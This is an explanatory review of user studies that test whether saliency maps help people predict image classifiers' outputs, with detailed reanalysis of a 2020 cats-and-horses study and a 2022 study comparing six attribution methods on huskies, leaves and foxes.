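# User studies of saliency maps: predicting a model's output, spotting its errors, naming its important features and estimating its accuracy

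## Saliency maps and what a user study of them measures

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that contributed to a machine-learning model's output, as estimated by an algorithm called an attribution method. For a photograph, the map is often a heatmap with warm colours where the estimated contribution was large, while for a sentence it highlights words. Researchers have offered attribution methods for more than a decade as a way for people to see why a model gave the answer it gave.

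A user study tests whether people can use saliency maps by showing the maps to participants, giving them a task about the model and scoring their answers. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 such studies of image models from 52 publications. It included measures of performance but not ratings of trust, preference or visual quality, because a person can like a map, and trust the model more after seeing it, without getting better at predicting the model's mistakes.

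### Classifiers and class scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" and "wolf". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The usual kind of classifier in this literature, a convolutional neural network, passes those numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Units in the later layers respond to larger and more meaningful things, such as parts of objects. The network's weights determine what each unit responds to, and training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of its training pictures correctly.

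The stack outputs one number per class, called the class score. The network's final answer is the class with the highest score, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write in *SmoothGrad* as $\mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{argmax}_c\, S_c(x)$, where $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for input $x$. A photograph that scores 4.1 for "wolf" and 2.7 for "husky" is therefore classified as "wolf", even if it shows a husky.

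An attribution method explains one class score at a time, so the same photograph should have different maps for "wolf" and "husky". The simplest method computes the gradient of the score, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly.

### How four methods compute their maps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map records where in the picture some pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, takes the weighted sum of the maps, and sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence for the class remains. The result, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the network VGG-16,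 which is stretched to cover the photograph.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weight for each patch so that the sum of the visible patches' weights predicts the output. The fit counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. LIME displays the patches with the largest positive weights.

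*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced **guided backpropagation**, which changes how a gradient travels back through the layers to the pixels. At each unit that blocks negative values, the method sets the backward signal to zero if that signal is negative or if the unit's input was negative during the forward pass. Keeping only positive signals makes the pictures crisp, but they are no longer strictly gradients.

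**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*) divides the class score among the input pixels. It works backward from the output, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each pixel ends up with a positive relevance if it is evidence for the class and a negative one if it is evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to words.

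These methods are old by the standards of machine learning, but they are still the ones researchers test. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) picked Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation as three of the most popular, and reported that the Grad-CAM paper had about 23,500 citations.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Researchers can test it without participants. For instance, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM had marked the patches that changed it most. Usefulness is how much a map improves a person's performance on a stated task, so the same map may help with one task but not another.

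Selvaraju and colleagues expected a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easily people can understand it, because a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would be the entire description of the network, which nobody can read. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the same conclusion and settled for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the picture it explains.

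A plain gradient map can be faithful to the model without helping a viewer predict its output. Each value is correct by definition, because it is the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. But when the map is drawn as a picture, it tends to be a scatter of specks that look random. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the specks reflect how the network classifies or are only meaningless small-scale variation in the gradient. Either way, the values describe the effects of tiny changes to one photograph, and a viewer can't use them to predict what the model will do with the next.

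Guided backpropagation is the usual example of the opposite failing, because people like its maps but the maps have little to do with the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes them as more appealing than plain gradients but not clearly better in any sense, though this is researchers' impression and not a survey result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change beyond recognition, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same.

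*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) ran its own version of the check and reported a conflicting result, that guided backpropagation does depend on the weights. The general point holds whichever result is right, because Adebayo and colleagues also had a clearer example, an edge detector. This is standard image software that traces outlines without using a model. Its output can easily pass for a saliency map, yet it would be identical for an accurate classifier and a broken one.

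### Four questions about one photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal. This classifier would label a husky standing on snow "wolf", and a saliency map for that photograph might mark the snow and leave the dog blank. Experimenters can ask a participant four different questions about this example.

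In a prediction task, the participant sees the husky without the label and has to predict the model's answer, "wolf". Knowing about dogs doesn't help and may mislead the participant, because the correct response is the model's error.

When asked *Is this answer right?*, the participant sees the label "wolf" and must reject it. Participants who can tell a husky from a wolf can do this without the map, while those who cannot must infer from the map that the model relied on snow, which is poor evidence for identifying an animal. The score also mixes the ability to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) with a general tendency to say that the model is right (acceptance bias).

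If participants are asked which features matter, the correct answer is the snow. The experimenters know this only because they planted the flaw themselves, and for an ordinary network nobody knows the correct answer. Even with a planted flaw, as Müller points out, a saliency map shows where the relevant region is but not what the model does with it. If the map marks a white foreground, the classifier could be responding to snow, to brightness or to the absence of grass.

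According to Kares and colleagues, studies that ask participants to estimate a model's accuracy usually ask what percentage of the images in some class it would label correctly. Suppose 30 of 100 husky photographs have snow or a pale foreground, so the snow classifier labels only the other 70 correctly. A participant who fully understands the flaw still cannot work out that number without knowing how common such photographs are.

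Knowing that snow makes this classifier answer "wolf" is enough to predict the model's answer. Many people don't need to know it to judge whether that answer is correct, and it isn't enough to estimate the model's accuracy. Success on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Where the simulation tests come from

Asking people to predict a model's output goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged a model's interpretability largely by the principle of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three kinds of evaluation instead. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally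 grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formula.

Most user studies of saliency maps are human-grounded in this sense because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim noted, lay participants are cheaper and more numerous than experts, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is. But it is difficult to judge an explanation when there is no real task for it to improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three experiments for this. In binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations, so it measures preference. The other two are simulation tests.

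In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

In *counterfactual simulation* as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the person also receives the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. For the husky on snow, a good reply would be to replace the snow with grass. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead had the experimenter edit the input and the participant predict the model's output for the edited version. They preferred this because it is easier to run at scale than collecting participants' own edits, and because the experimenter can check the predictions by running the model on the edited input. Some papers, such as *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), keep the original meaning, but *Not All Explanations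 Simulate Equally* (2026) follows the later one and defines counterfactual simulation as predicting the output for an altered version of an input that the participant has already seen, together with its output and explanation.

The counterfactual version is usually the harder of the two. The map on the original photograph supports both "it's the snow" and "it's the light ground" as explanations. If the snow is replaced with pale sand, a participant who has concluded that it's the snow will predict "husky", while one who has concluded that it's the light ground will predict "wolf".

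*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* treats simulation tests, in which participants predict a model's output, as evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility. This is attractive because a map can improve people's predictions only if it reflects the model and they can read it. But it also makes a low score hard to interpret, since the map may have been wrong about the model, or it may have been right and participants could not read it. A high score is ambiguous too, because an explanation can give away the answer to the test question without conveying how the model works, a problem known as leakage.

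### What a score has to be compared with

People need to see how a model behaves before they can predict its output. Studies therefore often start with examples, which are pictures shown with the model's answers, and then score participants on new pictures, called test items. The task differs greatly depending on where the saliency maps appear. If only the examples have maps, participants must infer a rule such as "snow means wolf" and apply it to pictures without maps. If the test items have maps, participants can use the map for each picture, but the experimenter has to choose which class the map explains. A map for the class that the model chose depends on the answer that participants are supposed to guess.

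The simplest baseline for a score is the chance level, the score expected from guessing. It is 50 percent with two equally common answers and 25 percent with four. It is higher when some answers are more common than others. If the model's output is "wolf" on 80 of 100 test items, a participant who always answers "wolf" scores 80 percent. Questions that ask participants to estimate the model's accuracy as a percentage have no such chance level, so the experimenter measures how far the estimate is from the true accuracy and must compare that error with the error under another condition.

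Participants can beat chance without help from a saliency map, so a study needs a no-map control, a condition identical to the tested one except that no map is shown. Suppose an animal classifier is right on 90 percent of the test items. A participant who recognises the animals, assumes that the model does too, and ignores every map will predict its output correctly 90 percent of the time. The benefit of the map is the difference in participants' performance between the two conditions. Experimenters can also choose the test items so that the model is wrong on half of them, which removes the advantage of assuming that it is right.

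Participants might do better with a saliency map than with no map even if the map conveys nothing about the model, because any highlighting could make them look longer or draw their eyes to the main object. A study can test for this with a control map that looks like an explanation but does not come from the model, such as a random pattern, a map of visually striking regions or the output of an edge detector. If participants do equally well with Grad-CAM and with the control map, then what Grad-CAM computes from the network has added nothing to their performance on that task. For studies with real users, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended a different baseline, explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help.

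Finally, the experimenter must decide who sees which map. In a between-participants design, each person sees only one kind. Kares and colleagues used this design to compare three methods, and calculated in advance that they would need 174 people to detect a small to medium difference between the groups. The design needs many participants because people differ in skill and patience, which makes the effect of the maps harder to detect. The three groups can be used to rank the methods, but showing that any of them is better than no map would require a fourth group without maps.

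In a within-participants design, each person works under several conditions and serves as their own comparison, which removes much of that noise and requires fewer people. The risk is carry-over from one condition to the next. Someone who has learned from a map that the classifier responds to snow will still know it when the maps disappear, so their no-map score will be too high. Experimenters can vary the order of the conditions from person to person. They can also use a different classifier in each condition, which prevents this carry-over but requires them to show that the classifiers were equally hard to predict.

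## Predicting detections and naming features: the cats and horses study of 2020

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph, and to list the features they thought it relied on. Half studied examples with saliency maps, and the other half studied the same examples without them. The maps improved the predictions only slightly, but the lists of features differed greatly between the two groups. The researchers knew of no earlier user study that had tested saliency maps on a network this complex.

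### The network, the photographs and the four groups

The researchers used VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. They took a copy that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further on PASCAL VOC, a collection of nearly 20,000 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A PASCAL photograph can contain several objects, so the network gives every class its own score between 0 and 1, unlike the wolf and husky classifier, which picks a single class. The network detects an object if the score for that class is above a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each class at the value that worked best on the training photographs.

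Each class has four possible outcomes. If the photograph contains a horse, the network either detects it (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). If there is no horse, the network either wrongly detects one (a false positive) or correctly reports none (a true negative). The researchers deliberately did not train the network to its best possible performance, because they wanted to know whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

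Each participant made predictions for the same 14 test images, seven about cats and seven about horses. Each set of seven had three true positives, two false negatives, two false positives and no true negatives. All 14 had middling scores. In pilot studies, people had found images with high scores easy to predict and images with scores near the threshold almost impossible.

Participants saw each test image with 12 examples from the training photographs, chosen because the network's second-to-last layer represented them similarly to the test image, which usually means that they look alike. Six were true positives, three were false negatives and three were false positives, and participants could see which was which. There were four groups of 16 participants. The first saw only the examples and their outcomes, the second also saw a saliency map beside each example, the third saw a bar chart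 of the ten highest class scores instead of the maps, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bar chart. This 2×2 design allowed the researchers to compare all 32 people who saw maps with all 32 who did not.

Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the maps, which show evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. Most pilot participants had preferred these maps to LIME's patches because the maps trace the outlines of objects. All participants had a technical background and earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

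### Why the test images had no maps

Participants saw saliency maps for the examples but not for the test image, so they had to apply what they had learned, perhaps that the network responds to legs, to a new photograph. This is difficult because someone can read all 12 example maps correctly and still not find a rule that works for the test image.

If participants had seen a map of the test image, they could have read part of the answer from it. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the class score, so a photograph with a high horse score tends to get a map with a lot of red. Alqaraawi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022), reports a later experiment in which 144 people did see the map. They rated the score they expected the network to give a photograph, on five levels from very low to very high, first without a map and then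 with one. Accuracy rose from 17 percent to 30 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent. People with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation did significantly better than people with Grad-CAM maps. Alqaraawi attributes this to Grad-CAM rescaling its maps, which hides the size of the score.

A participant can use the amount of red in this way without knowing anything about which features the network uses. The 2020 study prevented this by showing the test images without saliency maps.

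### A gain of less than one image in fourteen

Participants who saw maps correctly predicted the network's output on 60.7 percent of the test images, compared with 55.1 percent for those who saw none. They averaged 8.5 correct predictions out of 14 rather than 7.7, which earned them about 40 pence more in bonus payments. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). If maps had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur in about one such study in 22.

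The class scores had no significant effect, alone or combined with the maps. Neither the scores nor the maps changed how confident people were. The typical answer in every group was "slightly confident".

Alqaraawi and colleagues also split the predictions by outcome, and here the paper gives two sets of figures. In the results, participants were right on 79.4 percent of true positives, 46.9 percent of false positives and 36.7 percent of false negatives. In the conclusion, the figures for the errors are 49.2 percent for false positives and 43.8 percent for false negatives. The two sets are compatible because they cover different people. The first covers all 64 participants, and it reproduces their overall average of 57.9 percent. The second fits the 32 who saw maps, whose performance the conclusion is discussing at that point. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of correct answers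 in each half of the study, which the paper does not print:

| Outcome for the test image | Correct with maps | Correct without maps |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (6 images) | 153 of 192 (79.7%) | 152 of 192 (79.2%) |
| False positive (4 images) | 63 of 128 (49.2%) | 57 of 128 (44.5%) |
| False negative (4 images) | 56 of 128 (43.8%) | 38 of 128 (29.7%) |
| All 14 images | 272 of 448 (60.7%) | 247 of 448 (55.1%) |

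The conclusion describes accuracy as well below chance for both kinds of error. This overstates the result for false positives, where people who saw maps were one correct answer short of half.

The table also shows that most of the benefit came from false negatives, the photographs in which the network missed an animal. People with maps gave 25 more correct answers than people without, and 18 of those were on false negatives. Without maps, participants expected a detection in 65 percent of the images where the network made one and in 70 percent of those where it did not, so they could not tell the two apart. With maps, the figures were 68 and 56 percent, a real but small separation. Much of it depends on four photographs that every participant saw, and one or two of them could have produced most of it by chance. The researchers ran no statistical test on the separate outcomes, because they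 had not fully balanced the order of the images and had left out true negatives.

Participants did badly on the network's errors because they expected it to be right too often. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3 percent of their answers, but it was right on only 42.9 percent of the images. In his thesis, Alqaraawi suggests that participants may have answered an easier question, whether they themselves recognised a horse, instead of whether the network would. Someone who did this every time would predict the network's output correctly for all six true positives and incorrectly for all eight errors. The wording may also have contributed. Participants had to say whether the system would "recognise" a horse, and it is natural to answer no for a photograph without a horse, even if one suspects that the network will report one.

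### Always answering "detected"

The network detected the animal in five of the seven test images for each class, counting both true and false positives. A participant who always answered "detected" would therefore have scored 10 out of 14, or 71.4 percent. The average participant with maps scored about 11 percentage points lower.

Participants didn't know the proportions and could not have discovered them by trial and error, because they received no feedback until the end. But the examples contained a strong hint, since the network had detected the animal in nine of the 12 for every test image. Anyone who followed it by always predicting a detection would have beaten most of the others.

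A score of 60.7 percent, though above 50 percent, therefore doesn't show that people with maps had some understanding of the network. Comparing the two groups is more reliable, since everyone saw the same images. That comparison would still mislead if the maps had simply made people say "detected" more often, because on these images that alone raises the score. But by the counts above, people with maps said "detected" less often, in 64 percent of their answers compared with 67 percent for people without maps. Random answers at those rates would be right about 56 and 57 percent of the time, so the group with maps did a few points better than random answers would have, and the group without did slightly worse.

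An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing equal numbers of images in which the network does and does not detect the animal. This study also included no true negatives, so participants could have been right about every photograph without the animal by answering that the network would detect one. Including true negatives would have prevented this.

### How much evidence 64 people can give

Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10.9 points in each half. The gap between the halves was 5.6 points, so the size of the effect in standard deviations is $d = 5.6 / 10.9 \approx 0.51$. That is a respectable effect by the standards of psychology, but a study needs a fair number of people to detect it reliably. The usual target is 80 percent power, meaning that the study would find a significant difference four times out of five if an effect of that size exists. For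 two groups and the ordinary 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 60.$$

The 2020 study had 32 participants per group. If the true effect equals the observed one, a study of that size has only about a one in two chance of getting a significant result. A team repeating the study with 64 new people could easily find no significant effect, and this would not show that the first result was wrong.

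Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 32 people in each group, a gap had to be about 5.5 points to be statistically significant, and the observed gap was barely larger. If the true benefit of these maps is 3 points, a study of this size can find a significant benefit only by overestimating it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11 points, so the data fit a negligible benefit about as well as one twice the size reported.

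Another reason for caution is that the 2020 study was Alqaraawi's third attempt, as the thesis reports. In the first, 20 people at University College London browsed the training photographs freely before making ten predictions about horses and monitors. They scored 67 percent with maps and 65 percent without. In the second, 64 people online made 12 predictions about horses, cats, cars and buses, with examples matched to the test image by class score instead of appearance. Maps made no significant difference either, and people with maps did slightly worse on images with middling scores, the kind the 2020 study later used.

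In the second experiment, a participant who always answered "detected" would have scored 8 out of 12. Participants did better than this on images with high scores, averaging 9.15, but worse on images with middling scores, averaging 6.47.

Alqaraawi credits the better result of the third experiment to the visually similar examples. This is plausible because a rule like "it looks for legs" is easier to apply to a horse standing in the same pose. But he also cut the classes from four to two and asked people to write down features before predicting, and he never tested the three changes separately. Even if the maps never helped anyone, at least one of three independent tests would be significant about 14 percent of the time. Together, the three results suggest that example maps of this kind help very little with prediction, and perhaps not at all.

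### What people named, and what they knew

For every test image, participants also listed two or three features they thought the system was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. Many misread the question about ignored features, so the researchers analysed only the first list. They also excluded two participants who misunderstood the task.

Two of the researchers read the answers and sorted the features into two groups. The first contained things a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur, outline or a saddle. The second contained general attributes, such as colour, image quality and background. The researchers then calculated the share of each participant's named features that belonged to the first group.

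The share was 54.6 percent without maps and 83.9 percent with them. This effect is almost certainly real and is about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice as large as the effect on predictions. For horses, people who had seen maps wrote much more often about legs, outline, tail and belly, and less about colour and background.

This measure can't show that participants learned which features the network used, because nobody knew what those features were. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the maps helped participants to learn about some of them. The researchers scored an answer by whether a map could highlight the feature, not by whether the network depended on it. An answer of "legs" counted the same whether the network relied on the legs or on the fence behind them, and even if the map was an artefact of the attribution method.

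The tutorial had taught participants with maps that red areas supported the detection, so when a question asked what the system was sensitive to, anyone who had paid attention would name whatever was red. Participants shown the output of an edge detector would probably have named the same legs, tails and outlines. The study had no such control map, so the rise in the share shows only that people noticed the highlighting and repeated it.

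Another weakness is that "background" was sorted into the group of general attributes, although a saliency map can highlight background. The paper's first example of a map marks the rails underneath a train. If this network had used grass to detect horses, a participant who saw this in the maps and wrote "trees and grass" would have lowered their share. Likewise, a participant who noticed that a wolf classifier relied on snow could score worse for finding this flaw.

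The second experiment in the thesis supports the view that naming features is different from predicting the model's output. On images with high scores, people with maps mentioned a highlightable feature in 101 of their correct answers, compared with 59 for people without maps. The maps changed the reasons people gave, but the two groups got about the same number of predictions right.

Some later studies used networks whose important features were known. Alqaraawi's experiment with 144 people came close to this by covering parts of the animal and recording how far the score fell. When participants had to say which part mattered most, only maps he had built from the same covering procedure did better than an edge detector.

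Not every participant repeats what a map highlights. In the first experiment, two participants stopped relying on the maps after seeing them mark things outside the animal, and one complained that a map "can identify things that are not relevant". They were judging the maps by how well they picked out the horse. If the network was responding to those other things, the maps were correct and the participants ignored the most useful information in them.

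### Why the maps did not help more

Alqaraawi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the limits of what a saliency map can express. A map shows the evidence present in a picture. When the network misses a horse (a false negative), there is often very little evidence to show, so the map is nearly blank, and the researchers judged these maps almost useless. The viewer would like to know what was missing, but the map does not show, for example, that the score was low because the horse's legs were out of view.

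The researchers' complaint is about the maps shown beside the examples, so it is consistent with the counts above, in which most of the benefit came from test images where the network had missed the animal. A participant could learn from the true positives that the network responds to legs, and then notice that the new photograph shows none. The thesis describes one such case from the second experiment. The horse's legs were hidden in the test image, and the example maps tended to highlight legs. Of the 16 people with maps, 12 correctly predicted that the network would fail and gave the legs as their reason. Some of those without maps saw the horse's face and expected a detection.

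A map is also poor at showing properties of the whole picture. If the network fails on dark or low-contrast photographs, the map has no particular region to highlight. Participants without maps mentioned such properties fairly often, and the researchers worry that maps may steer people away from them. The data cannot settle this, because participants had room for only two or three features. Naming more features like "legs" necessarily left less room for ones like "contrast". It is also unclear whether such an effect would matter, because nobody established that brightness or contrast caused this network's mistakes.

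A red patch on a cat's nose shows that the nose counted towards this detection, but not whether the score would fall by 0.1 or by 0.6 without it, or whether the ears alone would be enough. Viewers need this information to predict whether a new score will clear a threshold. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a measure taken over many images, such as how strongly the presence of a nose generally affects the score for "cat".

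The study therefore argues that explanations of single images alone cannot give anyone a solid understanding of how such a network classifies images. Its argument about missing evidence and missing amounts is good, and it applies to more than this attribution method. The experiment is weaker support for such a broad claim. It tested one method on one network with two classes, in a session meant to last no more than 40 minutes, and participants learned whether their predictions were right only after the last one. People might do better with more practice, which a 2022 study tested by training participants repeatedly on a single classifier.

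## Learning to predict a classifier from examples: the three-dataset study of 2022

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues gave people three rounds of practice on a single classifier and tested them after each round. Saliency maps helped a lot when the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, somewhat when it sorted leaves, and not at all when it confused two kinds of fox. The study recruited 1,150 people and compared six attribution methods, so it could show differences between methods and between tasks that the cats and horses study could not.

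### Three rounds of study and test

In each round, a participant studied five pictures with the classifier's output beside each one, and then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw a saliency map beside each of the five examples. No participant saw maps of the test pictures, so the maps could not leak the classifier's output for them. The five latest examples stayed available during the test so that the score would not depend on memory. Participants never saw the true labels, because they didn't need them to predict the classifier's output and could confuse them with it. The same procedure works with a language model as the participant, as in *ConSim* (2025).

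Each person worked with one classifier under one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each. Six groups each saw maps from a different one of the six attribution methods, and a seventh group saw no maps. The eighth saw a control map, which marked the regions that stand out visually and did not depend on the classifier.

The participants were anonymous online workers who earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes, so Colin and colleagues checked that they were paying attention. Participants first practised on pictures of cats, where they had to infer a rule from maps and predict five answers correctly at the first attempt. They then had to pass a quiz on the instructions. Each test also included one of the examples still on display, so that participants could look up the answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check and analysed the responses of the remaining 723 of 1,150 participants.

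The practice and the quiz screened out 37 percent of the participants before the rest were split into conditions, so the loss could not favour one kind of map over another. But everyone in the analysis had already shown that they could find a rule with the help of a saliency map, so an average user may benefit less from one.

Two of the six methods were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which the paper calls "Saliency". Three others also use gradients:

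- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Under certain conditions this gives the same map as a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method in the cats and horses study.
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.
- **SmoothGrad**, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the photograph (80 in this study), which removes much of the speckle.

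The sixth method, **Occlusion**, slides a blank patch across the photograph and records how far the class score falls at each position.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

For the huskies and wolves, the researchers used the same network as Ribeiro and colleagues, InceptionV1, and a similarly biased set of photographs. The classifier relied on whether the background was snow or grass, and participants had to discover this. They saw photographs of which the classifier got only half right, so anyone who just named the animal would predict its output correctly 50 percent of the time.

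Colin and colleagues used leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae (the birches) and Celastraceae, that nobody can tell apart by leaf outline. People have to use subtler features, such as the veins and the edge. Paleobotanists face this problem with fossils. The participants were not botanists and had no prior opinion about the leaves, so they had to learn an expert's distinction from the classifier.

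The foxes came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was ResNet50, a standard network that nobody had deliberately biased. It often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, so the researchers could again choose a set of photographs half of which it got wrong. Participants had to work out when it would make a mistake. They knew that the network answered "red fox" half the time. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 percent, a strategy that would have beaten the average participant in the cats and horses study.

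### The usefulness score

Colin and colleagues measure how much the maps help by dividing one group's accuracy by another's:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $x$ is a test picture and $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer. $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a participant who has studied $K$ examples with maps. $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a participant who has studied the same $K$ examples without maps, so the zero refers to the absence of maps. $P$ is the proportion of test pictures on which the prediction matches the classifier's answer. $K$ is 5, 10 and 15 in the three tests.

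Suppose people with maps score 66, 78 and 84 percent in the three tests, and people without maps score 60, 65 and 70 percent. Then Utility-5 is 66/60 = 1.10, and Utility-10 and Utility-15 are both 1.20. The paper defines the overall score, Utility, as the area under the curve that these three values form, but the printed scores match a plain average to within about 0.01. The average here is 1.17. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

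The highest possible score depends on how well people do without maps. If they predict 75 percent of outputs correctly without them, perfect predictions with maps would give a score of only 1.33, while a group that starts at 62 percent could reach 1.61. Scores for different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to look at the accuracies as well.

### Large gains on huskies, none on foxes

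The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three tests, with the usefulness score in brackets.

| Maps beside the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
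| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, nearly four times the gain in the cats and horses study. People who saw its maps made less than half as many errors as people without maps. The Occlusion and SmoothGrad groups also scored significantly higher than the no-map group after correction for multiple comparisons. Grad-CAM helped after only five examples, when its group scored 77.6 percent and the no-map group 55.7. People with plain gradient maps needed more practice, starting at 53.9 percent and reaching 73.3 in the last test.

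On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. Grad-CAM and Occlusion were not, but this is weak evidence about which method is best. The five highest averages lie within 2.4 points of each other, and two groups of 30 people with the same real ability would typically differ by about 2 points after 21 predictions each. The paper's introduction names SmoothGrad as the most useful method, presumably because it was the only one to reach significance on both datasets. The evidence for Grad-CAM is at least as strong, since it did much better than SmoothGrad on the huskies and only slightly worse on the leaves.

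The plain gradient tied for the lowest score of the six methods on the huskies and for the highest on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains this. A snowy background is a large region, which a gradient map breaks up into scattered specks, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion mark it as one area. Leaf veins and edges are fine details that a gradient map can show but a coarse heatmap blurs. This explanation is sensible for the huskies, where the methods' scores differ widely, but the scores hardly differ on the leaves.

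Participants who saw the control map scored lower than those who saw no map on the huskies and the foxes, and slightly higher on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The gaps are 2 to 4 points and go in different directions, so they are weak evidence for that conclusion, but they show that highlighting alone doesn't produce gains like Grad-CAM's.

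None of the methods helped with the foxes. The best group was level with the no-map group, the other five scored lower, and the differences among all eight groups were not statistically significant. Practice did not help either, since people without maps scored 58.8 percent in both the first and the last test. With 30 people in a group, the researchers could have missed a benefit of 2 or 3 points, but they would probably have detected one of 8 or 10 points, like the one on the leaves.

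### Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps failed on the foxes because they were less faithful there. They used Deletion, an automatic metric that removes an image's pixels in order of their importance according to the map and tracks how fast the class score falls. A faster fall means a more faithful map. By this measure, the fox maps were no worse than the others. Within the datasets where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and the overall relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Two other faithfulness metrics, Insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

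This result is striking because the field ranks its methods largely by such metrics, but it comes from only 18 data points, one for each of six methods on three datasets. Six of these come from the fox dataset, where no method helped and the differences in usefulness may be noise. With six methods on one dataset, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach significance, so a moderate relation between faithfulness and usefulness could easily go unnoticed. The points are also not independent, because four of the six methods are variations on the gradient and all groups on one dataset share the same no-map group.

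The Deletion metric may be part of the problem. It must fill in the pixels it removes, and Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that it favours methods which use the same replacement internally. A low Deletion score may then reflect how the network responds to strange, partly erased images.

Faithfulness may still matter, since maps with a real connection to the classifier helped and the control map, which has none, did not. But the results suggest that, among methods that all have some connection, a better Deletion score is a poor reason to expect a more helpful map. Kares and colleagues compared automatic metrics with human performance again in 2025, using a different task.

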